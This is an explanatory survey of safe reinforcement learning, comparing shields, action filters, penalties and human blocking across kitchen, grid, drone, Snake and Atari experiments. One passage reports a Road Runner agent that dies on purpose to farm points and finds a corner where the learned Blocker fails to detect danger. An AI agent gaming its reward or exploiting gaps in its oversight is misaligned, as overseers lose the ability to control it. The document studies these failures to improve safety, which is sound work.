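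The other kitchen benchmarks test planning rather than training rewards. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) places six categories of hazard in 30 simulated kitchens and checks whether language models deal with them while doing chores. Farag and colleagues made sure each of their 243 household tasks has at least one safe plan. A test of a blocking measure needs the same guarantee, because a robot would fail any task without a safe plan, however well the measure worked.

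## Blocking unsafe actions under each reward

The same shield can protect agents with a task-only reward and agents with a penalty, because the reward isn't used to build it. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that rewards are irrelevant to determining which states are safe. Most shielding experiments nevertheless use one reward per task. Some of those rewards include a penalty and some don't, which affects what each result can show.

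### How to compute a shield

The designer starts with a model of the environment that keeps only the details relevant to safety. For the stove, these are whether the burner is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The designer marks the unsafe states, and a program then searches backwards from them, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains:

1. Put every unsafe state on a list of dangerous states.
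2. Add any state where, whatever the agent does, the environment could move it into a state on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.
4. In every other state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a state on the list.

The article gives the example of a drone flying near a building in a south-west wind. In one cell of the map, the wind could push the drone into the building whichever move it makes, so that cell goes on the list even though the drone hasn't hit anything yet. In a kitchen where the stove's knob is reliable, the list never grows, because a robot beside a lit stove can always switch it off. There, the shield blocks only the action of walking away.

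The agent receives the result as a mask over its actions. Suppose its policy at the lit stove is to walk away with probability 0.5, keep cooking with probability 0.3 and turn the knob with probability 0.2. The mask sets the probability of walking away to 0 and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent still chooses between the two safe actions and can keep learning which earns more reward.

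This method treats every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. If the knob sometimes sticks and the robot can't tell, the burner might still be on after any number of attempts, so the shield would never let the robot leave. A shield based on probabilities avoids this problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action a in state s as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s',\, h-1)$$

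Here P is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and p_min is the lowest chance any policy can achieve of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield allows actions whose risk is no higher than a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

If the knob sticks one time in ten, leaving after one attempt has a risk of 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0.05. A second independent attempt lowers the risk to 0.01, so the shield makes the robot try twice. A robot with a task-only reward would otherwise leave at once, so the shield adds three steps and lowers its return from 0.904 to 0.878. A robot with a penalty above about 0.11 would learn to try twice anyway, after which the shield would have no effect.

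The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole episode. An agent that took a fresh 5 per cent risk at each of ten steps would have an accident in about 40 per cent of episodes, and the shield would never block it.

#### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent with a limited view may not know which state it is in. The shield then tracks the set of all states that fit what has happened so far, called the belief support. After action a and a new observation z, the old set B becomes

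$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

where O is the chance of making observation z in state s′. The new set contains every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

The formula depends only on whether a probability is above zero, so the designer needs just a partial model that lists which transitions can happen, not how often they do. Omitting a possible transition would break the guarantee. If the shield only has to avoid unsafe states, the model can safely include transitions that can't happen, though they can make the shield more restrictive.

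The number of possible sets doubles with every state in the model, so shields are hard to compute for large environments. Carr and colleagues divide the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Their agents stayed safe in environments about 100 times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

### Six grids with a limited view

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an older and very thorough experiment, used shields of this kind in six grid tasks. The paper describes all six as having sparse rewards, but four of the rewards include penalties:

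| Task | What the agent must do | Reward for success | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 10 | None |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | 10 | None |
| Rocks | Find a valuable rock and deliver it | 10 for the rock, 10 for delivery | 10 for a dangerous rock |
| Avoid | Reach a corner without meeting patrolling robots | 1,000 | 1,000 if caught, 1 per step |
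| Intercept | Meet another robot before it leaves | 1,000 | 1,000 if it escapes, 1 per step |
| Obstacle | Get out of a maze of traps | 1,000 | 1,000 for a trap, 1 per move |

Only Refuel and Evade have a task-only reward. In Refuel, a collision or an empty battery ends the episode, so the agent loses its chance to earn the reward of 10 but receives no further penalty. The large penalty in Intercept is for failing at the task.

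The researchers trained agents with five standard algorithms: REINFORCE, DQN, DDQN, PPO and SAC. The violation counts come from REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes per task with at most one violation in each. They are averages over the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
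| Shield at first, then suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield at first, then phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63 per cent of training episodes included a violation. The shielded agents had no violations, as guaranteed, so this result mainly confirms that the program works.

In the last two rows, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. An agent that suddenly loses its shield has no experience of the actions the shield blocked. The researchers therefore phased it out by lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally tried those actions and learned from the result. In Obstacle the agent could lose 1,000, but in Refuel the episode only ended early. The shield still prevented some accidents during this period, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence of safe habits than the 27 during learning.

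#### Faster learning

The shield also gave agents early in training more successes to learn from. On the Obstacle grid, random moves led to a crash after about 12 steps without a shield and to the exit after about 47 steps with one. Random play without the shield ended with a heavily negative reward about 95 per cent of the time, so an unshielded agent early in training reached the exit in at most about one episode in 20. A shielded agent would probably reach it in most episodes.

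The shields in these tests helped partly with the task itself, because they also kept agents out of dead ends, where they could no longer reach the goal. A shield that only prevented accidents might speed up learning less.

Blocking unsafe actions worked much better than telling the agent which actions were safe. In one Obstacle test, an unshielded agent received its normal observation, the belief support and the shield's list of allowed actions. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the normal observation.

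The penalty of 1,000 did not make up for the missing shield in Obstacle either. In one example, an unshielded DQN agent was unsure which of several squares it was on. It estimated the value of moving south at 784, higher than for any other direction, although south was risky from some of those squares. It went south twice and hit a trap. A larger penalty probably would not have helped. Safe behaviour already earned more reward, about 950 for a shielded agent that reaches the exit in 47 random moves, but the DQN agent hadn't learned how to reach the exit safely.

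All these comparisons depend on the agents' limited view of the grid. When the researchers let agents see the whole grid, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield.

#### The comparison with a "dense" reward

The paper also compares its default rewards with its "dense" reward, a progress reward rather than a safety penalty. The researchers trained agents with the dense reward and then scored them on the original reward.

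The progress reward sped up learning in roughly the first 1,000 episodes, but it could leave the agent with a lower final score. It also seemed to encourage risky exploration in unshielded agents, which makes sense if the direct route to the target passes a hazard. Shielded agents consistently scored higher than unshielded ones under either reward. This is good evidence that a shield can still help an agent that gets frequent feedback about progress. The experiments do not show how much a shield adds to a safety penalty, because the researchers never trained agents on the same task with and without the penalty.

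#### Where the shield barely helped

Shielding made little difference to the reward in Evade. The shield often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the agent usually had an equally good move available or could scan the grid to find the other robot. The blocked actions would rarely have caused a collision. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1 per cent of episodes without the shield and 8 per cent with it. Even with the shield, then, an untrained agent succeeded only about once in a dozen episodes, because the shield prevents accidents but doesn't guide the agent to the goal.

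In Refuel, the shield lowered the reward when episodes were very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, and the shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so it may need several attempts to get across. An unshielded rover could risk running out of energy and often arrive in under 13 steps, while the shielded one ran out of time. The difference faded in longer episodes. A penalty for an empty battery would have made that risk less attractive, and the shield would have compared better.

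The drone demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* penalize collisions. In one of them, a second drone tries to hit the agent's drone. Across five runs, shielded agents earned more reward at first. Unshielded agents eventually learned to avoid the second drone and earned about as much, but they took much longer and collided while learning.

In another demonstration, wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing the drone off course. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with no shield. A shield with a threshold of 0 made the drone take the long way round a building, and the final reward was lower.

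### Penalties near the walls

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made an early direct comparison between blocking and penalties. Their "safety layer" is a safety filter for actions that are amounts, such as how far to turn a heat dial. It predicts a safety reading after the action as c(s) + g(s)·a, where c(s) is the current reading and g(s) is the effect of each unit of action. If the prediction exceeds a limit C, the filter makes the smallest correction that brings it back to the limit:

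$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - g(s)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)\cdot a - C}{g(s)\cdot g(s)}\right\}$$

Suppose a pan is at 170 degrees, the limit is 180, and each notch on the dial adds 5 degrees by the next step. The robot chooses 4 notches, which would heat the pan to 190. The fraction is 10/25, or 0.4, so the filter subtracts 5 × 0.4 = 2 notches and the pan reaches exactly 180. The formula assumes the robot risks breaking only one limit at a time.

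The researchers tested the filter on two kinds of task. In Ball, the agent steers a ball towards a moving target and earns a reward of up to 1 per step when the ball is very close. In Spaceship, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target and earns 1,000 on arrival and nothing otherwise. The episode ends if the agent leaves the permitted area in Ball or touches a wall in Spaceship.

For comparison, other agents trained without the filter but received a penalty of 1 in Ball or 1,000 in Spaceship for coming too close to a boundary. Six widths were tested for the penalised margin, and the best one was kept for each task. No width prevented all violations, and the number of violations followed no clear pattern as the width changed.

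In Ball, agents with the penalty did better than agents with the plain reward, and agents with the filter did better still. In Spaceship, agents with the plain reward failed to learn a reasonable policy, and adding the penalty produced strongly negative returns. Only agents with the filter succeeded, and they learned quickly. Across two versions of Ball and two of Spaceship, with 10 runs on each, agents with the filter had no violations.

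In Spaceship, the original reward is never below zero, so the negative returns must include the penalty. Both agents without the filter failed, and the one trained with the penalty also lost points for failing. The result therefore does not prove that the penalty made the ship fly worse.

The penalty was probably also a poor choice for this task. The researchers varied the width of the margin but not the size of the penalty. A ship that spends two steps in the margin loses more reward than it gains by reaching the target. In one version, the ship flies down a corridor of width 1, so the widest margin they tried, 0.23 on each side, covers almost half of the corridor. An agent early in training would collect many penalties there before its first success.

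The count of zero violations excludes any violations during the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that the researchers used to train the filter's prediction model. They argue that real systems often have such records already. They did not test the filter together with the penalty, so the experiment covers three of the four conditions needed to measure how the two interact.

### Islands and bridges

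*Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (Haas-Heger, 2021) compares two ways of blocking unsafe actions under two rewards. The dissertation is about robot hands, where most finger movements would drop the object. In a simplified version of this problem, an agent crosses a flat map of islands joined by narrow bridges. The episode ends when the agent steps off the edge or reaches the goal.

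The "simple shield" cancels any step that would leave the safe area, so the agent stays where it is. The "smart shield" is a safety filter that replaces such a step with the nearest safe one. The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The dense reward is the negative of the distance to the goal at every step, so it reflects progress but includes no separate penalty for falling.

Both shields greatly increased the success rate under both rewards. They performed about equally well, but only the smart shield produced agents that always succeeded, and these agents needed fairly large neural networks. The simple shield's known weakness is that an agent that always makes the same choice in the same place will propose the same forbidden step forever.

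Without a shield, agents succeeded more often with the sparse reward than with the dense one. Haas-Heger does not explain this, but the dense reward can favour falling off an edge over reaching the goal. Suppose the agent starts 4 units from the goal, moves 1 unit per step and loses points equal to its current distance before each move. It loses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points by walking to the goal, but only 4 by stepping off a nearby edge, which ends the episode. A shield prevents the fall, and since the agent keeps losing points if it stands still, the best remaining policy is to walk to the goal. Part of the shield's benefit under the dense reward may come from compensating for this flaw in the reward.

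### Shields built from experience

All these methods need a model or some data before training starts. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, let the agent begin with no shield and built one from its accidents. Every 1,000 episodes, a program used the records so far to build a small model of what leads to danger, then computed a new shield from it. During training, the shield allowed untried actions, because blocking them would have prevented exploration.

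The agents had to cross slippery grids without falling into pits. They earned 100 for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit, and lost 0.5 per step. Some grids also had intermediate goals worth 20. The researchers repeated each test 30 times for 30,000 episodes, and the results depended heavily on the layout:

| Layout | Small grids | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag, with slippery tiles beside the pits | Almost no difference | Shielded agents did better on average |
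| Slippery shortcuts | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| Walls | Almost no difference | Shielded agents did better |

In the fourth-smallest zigzag grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest zigzag grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently by the end of training. The shielded agents' results varied more from run to run. In the largest zigzag grid, some shielded agents still had many violations late in training, perhaps because the learned models missed some dangers.

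Every agent here received a penalty for falling into a pit that was as large as the reward for success, and the shield still helped in the larger grids. An agent had to fall many times to learn from the penalty where the pits were, and each fall ended its search for the goal. In the shortcut grids, agents learned to avoid the pits without the shield, so adding it made little difference.

More recent work examines what happens when the learned model is wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields that allow for uncertainty in the data. It compares them with shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, which often lead to high reward but can allow unsafe behaviour. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield during training. The agent sometimes has to try actions that the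 current shield does not allow, or the shield would never get the data to correct itself. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that a shield can add to a penalty. Its agents learn only from a fixed set of records. In all four benchmarks, unsafe states have a negative reward and safe states never do. The shield still improved results, especially with small datasets and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With few records, an agent may see too few penalties to learn which actions lead to them, but the shield can still rule those actions out. With small datasets in the Frozen Lake benchmark, however, shielded agents learned policies that were safe but so cautious that they earned barely more than zero.

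### False alarms

A shield or filter can also block safe actions by mistake. These mistakes are particularly harmful with a task-only reward, because they may keep the agent from ever reaching the one event it could learn from.

Doan, Le and Ta (2025) demonstrated this in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, using three grids crossed by lava. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. It earned a reward only at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode. An existing filter used experience from related grids to give each action in a state a value, and treated an action as unsafe if its value was below the average for that state.

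Under this rule, nearly every state has an "unsafe" action, even in the middle of an empty room. If three harmless actions have values of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.77, the filter rejects the last one because it is below the average of about 0.787. The filter blocked rejected actions 95 per cent of the time. If the route to the goal required three wrongly rejected moves, an agent would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through all of them at the first attempt.

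Agents with this filter earned nothing in any of the three grids. They had the fewest violations, but a map of their movements in one grid shows that they stayed near the start. An unprotected agent explored that whole grid and reached the goal, but had far more violations.

Doan and colleagues fixed the filter by adding a check on the state. A neural network compares the current view with remembered views from just before past accidents, and the filter examines the proposed action only if the current view is similar to one of them. Agents with this version explored the whole grid and reached the goal. They earned the most reward of the five methods in two of the three grids, though results varied widely in the two harder ones. They had more violations than agents with the original filter but far fewer than unprotected agents. The researchers ran each method only three times, so the exact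 ranking is uncertain, but the original filter clearly failed to earn any reward.

### Choosing a better replacement

Even a filter that blocks only unsafe actions can stop an agent from finishing its task if it chooses poor replacements. If a kitchen robot's filter replaced "walk away from the lit burner" with "stand still", the robot might stand at the stove all evening. Replacing the unsafe action with "turn the knob" would let the robot finish.

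*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tested this problem in two small grids that changed after training. The agent had learned with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and penalties of 50 for a collision and 1 for each step. In the first grid, new obstacles blocked its usual route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step.

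The basic filter replaced any unsafe move with stopping. The predictive version looks a few steps ahead. If the agent's plan would become unsafe, it simulates what would happen from nearby states with the filter active, updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates, and picks the best safe action. The table gives the number of steps to the goal as a multiple of the fewest possible, averaged over several starting points:

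| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Collided | Collided |
| Stop when unsafe | Never arrived | 1.000 |
| Predictive, no steps ahead | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive, one step ahead | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive, two steps ahead | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Retrained in the new grid, no filter | 1.000 | 1.354 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to get the agent around the new obstacles, but it took about 1.15 seconds of computing time per step in the first grid, compared with 0.72 for the retrained agent. Looking two steps ahead took 1.76 seconds.

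The collision penalty from training did not help the unfiltered agent, because the agent had learned to avoid the old obstacles and had never encountered the new ones. The basic filter prevented the collisions in both grids, but its perfect score at the gate was lucky. The gate happened to open almost immediately, so waiting was the best choice. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been quicker, but the agent with the basic filter would still have waited in front of it.

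## Adding penalties to blocking, and removing the block

If a filter always stops a robot from leaving a lit burner, the robot never learns what is wrong with leaving one. Suppose the filter in a kitchen replaces "walk away" with "turn the knob". Whichever of the two actions the robot proposes, it takes the same 12-step route and earns 0.886, so training gives it no reason to prefer either proposal.

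An ordinary safety penalty doesn't help, because the filter prevents every violation and the robot never pays. The designer has to penalise the attempt instead. For a robot that stops learning before the filter comes off, the options compare like this:

| Training | What the robot learns to propose | Violations per dinner with the filter | Violations per dinner without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, no filter | Walking away | 0 | 1 |
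| Task reward, filter | Either | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Violation penalty, filter | Either | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Attempt penalty, filter | Turning the knob | 0 | 0 |
| Violation penalty, no filter | Turning the knob | 0 | 0 |

The last two robots end up behaving the same way, but the one without a filter had to leave burners on during training to learn that behavior. It also needed a penalty above the usual minimum of about 0.02. With the filter on, the two proposals earn the same reward before any penalty, so an attempt penalty of 0.001 is enough.

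If the robot keeps learning after the designer removes both the filter and the attempt penalty, the careless route earns 0.018 more again, and the robot may go back to it. (The grid experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* used a different remedy, phasing the shield out while the agent was still learning.)

### Charging for the size of the correction

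The simplest attempt penalty is a fixed charge each time the filter acts. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, got their best results from a charge that grows with the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

Here a is the action the agent proposed, a_safe is the action the filter allowed, and α sets the size of the penalty. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all the controls.

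In the heat dial example, the filter allows at most 2 notches. With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 3 notches, 0.04 for 4 and 0.36 for 8.

Without the penalty, all three proposals have the same result, because the filter turns each of them into 2 notches. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". It is a problem for the many learning algorithms that improve an action by checking whether slightly more or less of it would have a higher value. Suppose the food does best with 1 notch, which is worth 0.9, while 2 notches are worth 0.8. Every proposal above 2 is then also worth 0.8. If the robot proposes 4 notches, 3.9 and 4.1 have the same value, so it gets no signal to turn the heat down and never discovers that 1 notch is better.

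The penalty gives this flat stretch a slope of −2α(a − 2) at a proposal of a notches, or −0.04 at 4 notches, which pushes the proposal down towards 2. Below 2 the filter no longer interferes, and the task reward moves the robot's proposal the rest of the way to 1.

Only some of the information disappears. If the robot also controls how fast it stirs and the filter doesn't change the stirring, the robot can still learn about stirring while the filter corrects the heat. In general, the gradient vanishes only in the direction of the correction, at right angles to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues also point out that it vanishes only if the value estimate is accurate. A neural network that has learned the values imperfectly may still give some gradient in that direction, which can even help.

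Other designs make the filter the last stage of the robot's policy and compute how the filtered action changes with the proposal. The derivative in the direction of the correction is then exactly zero, however poor the value estimate is. A penalty in the reward can't restore it, so Markgraf and colleagues either add a term to the training objective or train a second network to predict future correction penalties. With TD3, one of their two algorithms, the better of the two fixes always did at least as well as a reward penalty with an ordinary filter, but training through the filter took 3 to 12 times as long.

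In theory, the penalty α can be any positive number. Whatever a robot achieves with the filter's corrections, it could also achieve by proposing the corrected actions itself, without incurring the penalty. The penalty therefore leaves the best filtered behaviour unchanged, much as a penalty of any size worked for the stove with the perfect knob. During training, however, a robot that explores close to the limit will sometimes cross it by chance, and a large α may teach it to stay too far from it.

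### Where the correction penalty helped and hurt

Markgraf and colleagues measured this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used two algorithms. A2C learns a probability for each action, and TD3 learns a single action for each situation. The filter was on throughout. The table gives the average return for each penalty size, and returns closer to zero are better:

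| Task and algorithm | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Obstacles, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
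| Building, A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Building, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little. The large ones fit the explanation fairly well. Without a penalty, the A2C pendulum agent needed about 170 corrections per episode and performed terribly. A penalty of 0.5 cut the corrections to less than one per episode and recovered most of the lost performance. The TD3 agent on the same task almost never needed correcting, so there was nothing for a penalty to fix, and adding one made the agent worse.

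On the obstacle course, something always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action lies right at the edge of the safe set, and heavy penalties conflict with the task. They also failed to reduce the A2C agent's corrections, which rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 with a penalty of 1 or 2. In the building task, the TD3 agent's corrections fell from 17 to none, but its return got worse, which isn't worthwhile if the filter is going to stay on anyway.

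### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the effect of removing the filter. They trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. It earned a form of progress reward, up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum total of 250. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving that area. The filter looked 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and made the smallest change to the drone's action that still left it a safe way to continue.

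One group of agents trained with the filter, a correction penalty α, and episodes that started only from states the filter could keep safe. The other group trained with none of these, but paid a fixed penalty β for each step outside the limits. The researchers then tested every agent with the filter on and with it off, using five training runs per setting:

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
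|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the returns are close together, and their standard deviations of about 13 to 17 are as large as the differences between them. Testing only this way would suggest that α hardly matters. With the filter off, agents trained with a small α could barely fly the course because they had come to depend on the corrections. Agents trained at α = 10 kept their average return without the filter, though with a standard deviation of 50. The size of the penalty very probably explains this difference, since the other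 settings are the same in all four of these rows.

Every group of drones broke the limits once the filter was off, including those with good returns at α = 10 and 100, although they did so less often as α or β increased. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on. The agents trained without the filter earned more when it was off, presumably because they could follow the path outside the permitted area, much as the robot with the task-only reward earns more by leaving the burner on.

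Both penalties also made the flight smoother. A controller that keeps pushing against its filter produces jerky motion, known as chattering. The measure of how fast the drone's inputs changed fell from 16.4 with no penalty to 3.2 at β = 1, and from 9.4 at α = 0.1 to 3.0 at α = 100.

The comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret because the filtered agents differed in three ways at once. The researchers also tested every combination of the three changes at α = 1. Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training, starting from safe states sped up learning considerably, and the correction penalty raised the return. With all three changes, each training step took about five times as long, but the agents needed fewer steps.

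On a real drone flying a similar path with the filter on, agents trained with the violation penalty (β = 1) scored almost as well as those trained with the full combination of measures (α = 1). Over five flights, the average score out of 375 was 311.7 for β = 1 and 316.1 for α = 1, compared with 263.5 for agents trained with neither filter nor penalty. Training took place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody, and 14.3 per cent of steps were in violation with β = 1, compared with 6.3 per cent with α = 1.

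### Snake agents that lost their shield

In a two-player version of Snake, penalising agents for blocked actions didn't fully prepare them to play without the shield that blocked those actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built the shield to work during the game. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each direction at the next crossing, then blocks the risky ones.

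The agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close. An agent that collides with the other snake's body loses the game, so the reward already includes a safety penalty. The shielded agents rarely or never received this penalty during training, depending on how strict the shield was.

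Two of the agents trained with an "informed" shield, which subtracted 100 for every action it blocked, whether or not the agent had chosen that action. The strict shield used a risk threshold of 1 per cent and the permissive one 50 per cent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
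| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, blocked actions cost 100 | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, blocked actions cost 100 | 741 | 925 |

When the shield was removed, the agent trained with the strict shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one, and adding the penalty recovered 78 of those wins. With a shield during play, the four agents were about equally good, and differences of a dozen wins could easily be chance. Not every loss is a collision, since a snake can also lose by eating too slowly. But Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions at intervals during training, with the shield off, and found that the agent trained without a shield learned to avoid them better.

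They suggest that the penalty may have come too early. The shield blocks a move because it could lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent loses reward for a move that looks harmless and never experiences the crash. An unshielded agent receives its penalty when it crashes.

The strictness of the shield affected how much an agent learned from the penalty. A second, more cautious agent earned reward mainly for apples. It had clearly fewer collisions in unshielded tests after training with the strict informed shield than after training with a shield that gave no penalties. The permissive informed shield produced no such improvement. It blocked only very dangerous moves, so the agent received no penalty for moderately risky ones.

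### Human blocking in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined blocking with a penalty for attempting forbidden actions and compared this with a penalty alone. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something forbidden, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

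The researchers chose one "catastrophe" per game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level. The comparison agent also began under human blocking, but once the blocking ended, it had only the penalty.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking and penalties, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. Agents with only the penalty did better than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing catastrophes. The 2018 conference version of *Trial without Error* charts their total at below 80 in Pong and above 100,000 in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders figure is weak evidence about penalties in general, because the training program cut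 every reward to 1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for a single hit.

The blocked agents also improved faster and earned much more reward. Part of that gap appears because the charts subtract the penalties from the reward. The Space Invaders chart goes down to about −400, although the game has no negative scores.

#### Forgetting the penalty

In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe, so the failures didn't happen because the penalty was too small. Saunders and colleagues traced them to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty. Further training gradually overwrites what the network had learned about the zone, until the agent enters it again.

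They tested this by counting how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. The agent normally picks its actions with some randomness, so they also tried making it always take its favourite action:

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 |
| On | Always the favourite | 0.079 |
| Off | Random | 0.003 |
| Off | Always the favourite | 0 |

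Removing the randomness didn't reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, but turning off learning did. This is good evidence that the attempts came from forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game could still give the forbidden action a probability anywhere from one in a billion to 0.3. A fixed Blocker isn't affected by forgetting, so it complements the penalty while the agent keeps learning, but adds much less once training has ended.

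#### One detector for both

In Road Runner, agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the harder second one. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and then retraining the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

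The penalty gave no protection in the corner because the same network triggered both the penalty and the block. A penalty applied whenever the game recorded a lost life would have covered the corner.

Penalties can also make a good Blocker harder to build, since the network needs examples of attempts. The human time required is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts the network needs to see. In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Space Invaders, the agent learned from its first penalties to stay at the left edge of the screen, so it never shot at the other two barriers. The researchers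 had to start some episodes in the middle or on the right to get those examples.

### Fading penalties before a person steps in

A person often intervenes only after several bad moves, so penalising just the last one may miss the cause. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty backwards. Their robot arm starts from a fixed policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to it. A person takes over when the arm seems likely to fail, cause damage or get stuck. The reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure, and the steps before an intervention lose a little more:

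$$\tilde{r}_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda \rho^i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I - 1$$

Here t is the last step before the person takes over. With λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, the last step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018. If someone stopped the cooking robot at the kitchen door, the step towards the door would lose the most, and the earlier step away from the stove would lose less.

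Only the first two interventions in an episode count, so these penalties total at most 0.196, or about 2 per cent of the reward for success. Without this cap, the penalties could outweigh that reward early in training, when a person may step in many times per episode.

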